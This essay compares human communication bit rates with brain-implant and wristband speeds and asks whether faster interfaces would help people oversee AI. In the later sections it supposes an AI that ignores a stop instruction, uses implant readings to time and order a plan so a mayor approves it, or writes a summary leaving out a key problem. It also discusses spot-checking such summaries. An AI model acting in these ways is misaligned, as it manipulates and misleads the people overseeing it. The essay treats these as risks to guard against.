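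Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think far more than they can express the "Musk illusion". People could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

This prediction goes beyond the evidence. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that all these rates come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. However, nobody has measured such a stream. The typist in the example is copying, and most people write more slowly when they have to decide what to say, probably not because of their fingers.

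### What the body adds

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply to Zheng and Meister.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a rough calculation of how much higher the rate might be. It considers 14 major joint groups, gives each ten possible positions and updates them ten times a second:

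14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second

This estimate treats every position as completely unpredictable, although a knee that is straight now will probably still be straight a tenth of a second later. If each joint stayed where it was nine times out of ten, and the joints moved independently, the rate would fall to about 110 bits per second. That is still far above 10 bits per second, so Sauerbrei's point holds.

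Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly in perception. In one experiment they cite, kittens grew up seeing only stripes that were close to vertical, and their brains adapted. The range of angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to about 40, so learning this took only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This suggests that the brain can adapt to its surroundings without storing much information, but it does not answer an objection about walking.

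The two sides are measuring different things. In Jiang's example, a person turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes many small finger corrections to carry out one decision. Zheng and Meister count only the decision. Sauerbrei accepts their argument as it applies to conscious tasks, and described it to the Times as "pretty airtight".

The lower rate is usually the one that matters for directing AI, because the signals that keep a person upright do not indicate which of two plans that person prefers. The higher rate matters when someone uses an implant to move a robotic body. For example, a woman's decision to cross an icy street on robotic legs takes very little information, but either her nervous system or the software must make hundreds of small corrections as she walks. A high-bandwidth implant could let her make more of them herself.

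### How fast implants and wristbands are

Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant known as P15 controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, beating the company's earlier record of 10.39. Neuralink says this is better than most able-bodied people can do. In January, it put ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so their figures are hard to compare.

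In a common version of the test, one square in a grid lights up and the person has to click it. With N squares, the rate is:

log₂ (N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts as 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second is about 1.15 correct clicks per second. The computer chooses the squares, so the score measures how quickly people can point at a target and gives little information about how quickly they can decide what they want.

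It also doesn't convert directly into words. Someone using those clicks to choose letters would write about 14 words a minute. They could probably go faster with large letter keys, which are easier to hit than small squares, but each letter of English still carries only about one bit.

For speech, Neuralink reports 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) notes that this result comes from one participant in the first week of use. Tesla North reports that participants who imagine finger movements type at 40 words a minute, and that Neuralink is aiming for 140 in its speech trial.

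Muscle sensors worn on the wrist need no surgery. They detect the electrical activity of muscles that move the hand, and software turns these signals into text as the user writes with a finger on a table. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported a typical handwriting speed of 20.9 words a minute with such a wristband. In a separate test, the wristband correctly detected 0.88 gestures per second. It worked for new users without training on their data.

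| Way of producing words | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Speaking at the recommended pace for a presentation | 160 |
| Expert typing | 120 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one person | 75 |
| Speech implant in Card's study, average at home | 56 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 |
| Typing implant, best participant | 22 |
| Meta wristband, handwriting | 21 |

On Zheng and Meister's assumptions, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and Neuralink's target of 140 would be about 12. Implants can therefore greatly help people who have lost their speech or the use of their hands. Musk thinks an implant could have let Stephen Hawking communicate as fast as people do in ordinary conversation. But no implant in the table is faster than an able-bodied speaker.

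Musk still expects this to change. On 30 October 2026, he wrote that output would "vastly exceed" the fastest speech or typing within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). To reach a megabit by August 2029, Neuralink would have to increase its cursor record about 88,000-fold. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) says that the company had only 21 participants at the end of January and that no health authority had approved its devices for general use.

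Some implants can already record more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second for its device, but it tested the device in sheep that were listening to tones. The test therefore measured information about what the sheep heard, not what they intended. The company cautions that this performance may not carry over directly to other uses.

Jiang distinguishes the signals an implant can record, the brain states software can identify from them, and what the person means to express. Several words may be active in the brain before someone picks one. An implant that sent all of them would have a higher data rate, even though the person meant to say only one. Jiang expects that as recording improves, the time people need to form and confirm a message will become a larger part of the delay.

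Today's implants are too slow to prove that thought limits the speed of communication, because their electrodes and software limit it too. A fairer test would let people with much better implants compose their own messages and check that the text matched what they meant. If their speed kept rising well beyond that of fast speakers, Zheng and Meister's prediction would be wrong.

### Knowing what to tell the AI

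Even if implants became much faster, people would still have to decide what to tell the AI. Suppose an AI writes a 500-page plan to rebuild a city's water system, and the mayor has to approve it. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, she needs ten hours to read it. Saying "yes" takes about a second, so an implant that sent her answer instantly would shorten the whole task by only about a second.

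Even after reading the plan, she cannot tell whether it is safe if she does not know which chemicals corrode old lead pipes. She could ask a water engineer, whose advice might completely change her answer without changing how fast she gives it.

Musk concentrates on what people send, but people also have to take in what the AI has done. At 45 bits per second, the highest rate for reading in Zheng and Meister's table, a person would need about 700 years to read one second of an AI's output at a terabit per second. Much of that output might be repetitive or unimportant, but she would still need someone or something to tell her which parts mattered.

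Musk partly acknowledged the problem when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that other people would need implants too, because otherwise they could not absorb the signals fast enough. A supporter could argue that an implant might one day put an idea into the mayor's mind, so that she understood the plan without reading it. Jiang doubts that stimulation could instantly teach a physical skill such as riding a bicycle, which depends on practice with a particular body, but leaves open whether it could convey facts and concepts. Nobody has shown that it can convey something as complicated as the plan for the water system. Even if it could, the mayor would need some way to check whether her new beliefs were true.

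In Ashby's terms, a faster channel gives a person more possible responses, but they still have to know which one is right. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands, although they could have clicked "no" just as easily. A faster way to answer would not have helped them notice the danger.

Control may also need very little information, as with an emergency stop button. In an election with four candidates, each vote carries at most two bits, but voters can remove a government because officials and soldiers accept the result. If an AI ignores an instruction to stop, sending it more information will not necessarily make it obey.

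Musk's own comparison with the brain, if it is right, shows that something fairly simple can direct something much more intelligent. He describes the cortex, which thinks and plans, as much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with hunger and sex. Yet the cortex spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system. A supporter of faster interfaces could attribute this to the very fast connection between the two, but hunger is a simple message, and the cortex acts on it because of how the brain works.

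A faster implant would let one person send more instructions to an AI, but it would not settle what the AI should do when people disagree. Combining the wishes of a city, let alone the world, would still require something like voting and negotiation. If only a few people had implants, they might also gain influence over everyone else.

### A channel that runs both ways

A brain interface can also carry information into the brain. Neuralink plans a second product, Blindsight, that would stimulate the visual cortex so that blind people could see. A connection that helped people understand AI would need to send them information too, and an AI could use the connection to influence their decisions.

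It might not need to stimulate the brain to do this. Jiang notes that better recordings could reveal attention, emotion, tiredness and actions that a person is preparing but may still cancel. If the mayor's implant showed that she became doubtful whenever the plan's cost came up, the AI could move the cost to the end or mention it when she was tired. Her "yes" would still be her own decision in an ordinary sense, but it would depend more on how the AI had presented the plan.

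Stimulation could affect her more directly. Some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes deep in the brain to treat their movement problems. In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues found that these patients slowed down over difficult choices when the stimulation was off, but not when it was on. The stimulation removed a pause that normally gives people time to think, without directing them to a particular choice.

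This shows that a device can affect a decision without giving the person any new information or argument. Someone who felt entirely in control might not notice, just as people in the cursor experiments often believed they had caused random movements. It does not show that an AI could make someone approve a water plan. The effect was incidental to a medical treatment, and today's cursor and speech implants mainly record brain activity.

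Supporters could reply that the same access would help AI understand people. An AI that could detect what pleased or worried them would not have to rely on a few typed words, and could respond to wishes they had trouble expressing. This might help a person who struggles to speak, but wanting something is different from deciding to get it. A man on a diet may want a cake and still decide not to buy it. If an AI ordered the cake because his brain responded to a picture of it, the AI's extra information about him would have reduced his control.

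One safeguard is to send the AI only messages that the person has confirmed. A separate device could turn brain activity into text, show the text to the person and delete the rest of the data. The AI would then receive little more information than a typed message contains, but this would greatly reduce the bandwidth Musk wants.

### Choosing goals and checking summaries

Zheng and Meister favour goal selection. A paralysed person who can speak could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words, such as "sip beer". For blindness, they similarly suggest a device that describes the people and objects that matter, instead of sending a whole camera image into the nervous system. This would convey useful information without surgery, though it would not replace sight.

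Neuralink is also developing interfaces that save the user effort mainly by having software do more of the work. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes a prototype in which a user thinks "Hey Neuralink" and gives a task to an agent that runs on Grok, Musk's AI model. Chip.pl describes a cursor that jumps straight to the object the user seems to want.

Suppose a man with a brain implant thinks, "Order my usual curry for seven." At 75 words a minute, the implant takes about five seconds to send this to an AI agent, much less time than he would need to find the restaurant and choose each dish with a cursor. He keeps control over dinner if the agent knows his usual order and asks before changing it. If the restaurant has closed and the agent chooses another without asking, asking him first would have prevented the mistake, and a faster implant would not.

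For complicated decisions, people also need better summaries. The mayor could ask for one page with the cost of the water plan, its main risks and the choices that would be hard to reverse. She could read it in a minute or two and spend the rest of her time considering those points. But if the AI that wrote the plan also writes the summary, it could leave out the problem she most needs to know about.

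She could have an engineer compare part of the summary with the full plan. Suppose the summary misrepresents ten of the plan's 500 pages. An engineer who checks 50 pages at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If the summary misrepresents only one page, the chance falls to 10%. Random checks are therefore more likely to catch widespread errors than a single dangerous one. To check that the drinking water would be safe, the engineer should find the pages that affect it and test the proposed chemicals on a sample of old pipe.

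Musk could object that a city or company that waits for all this checking will fall behind one that does not. This is the strongest part of his case, but a faster implant would not shorten the test, because the pipe would take just as long to corrode. For decisions that could cause serious harm, governments could require every company to wait for such tests, so that none gained an advantage by skipping them. This rule would delay useful projects, and it would work only if governments could detect and punish companies that broke it.
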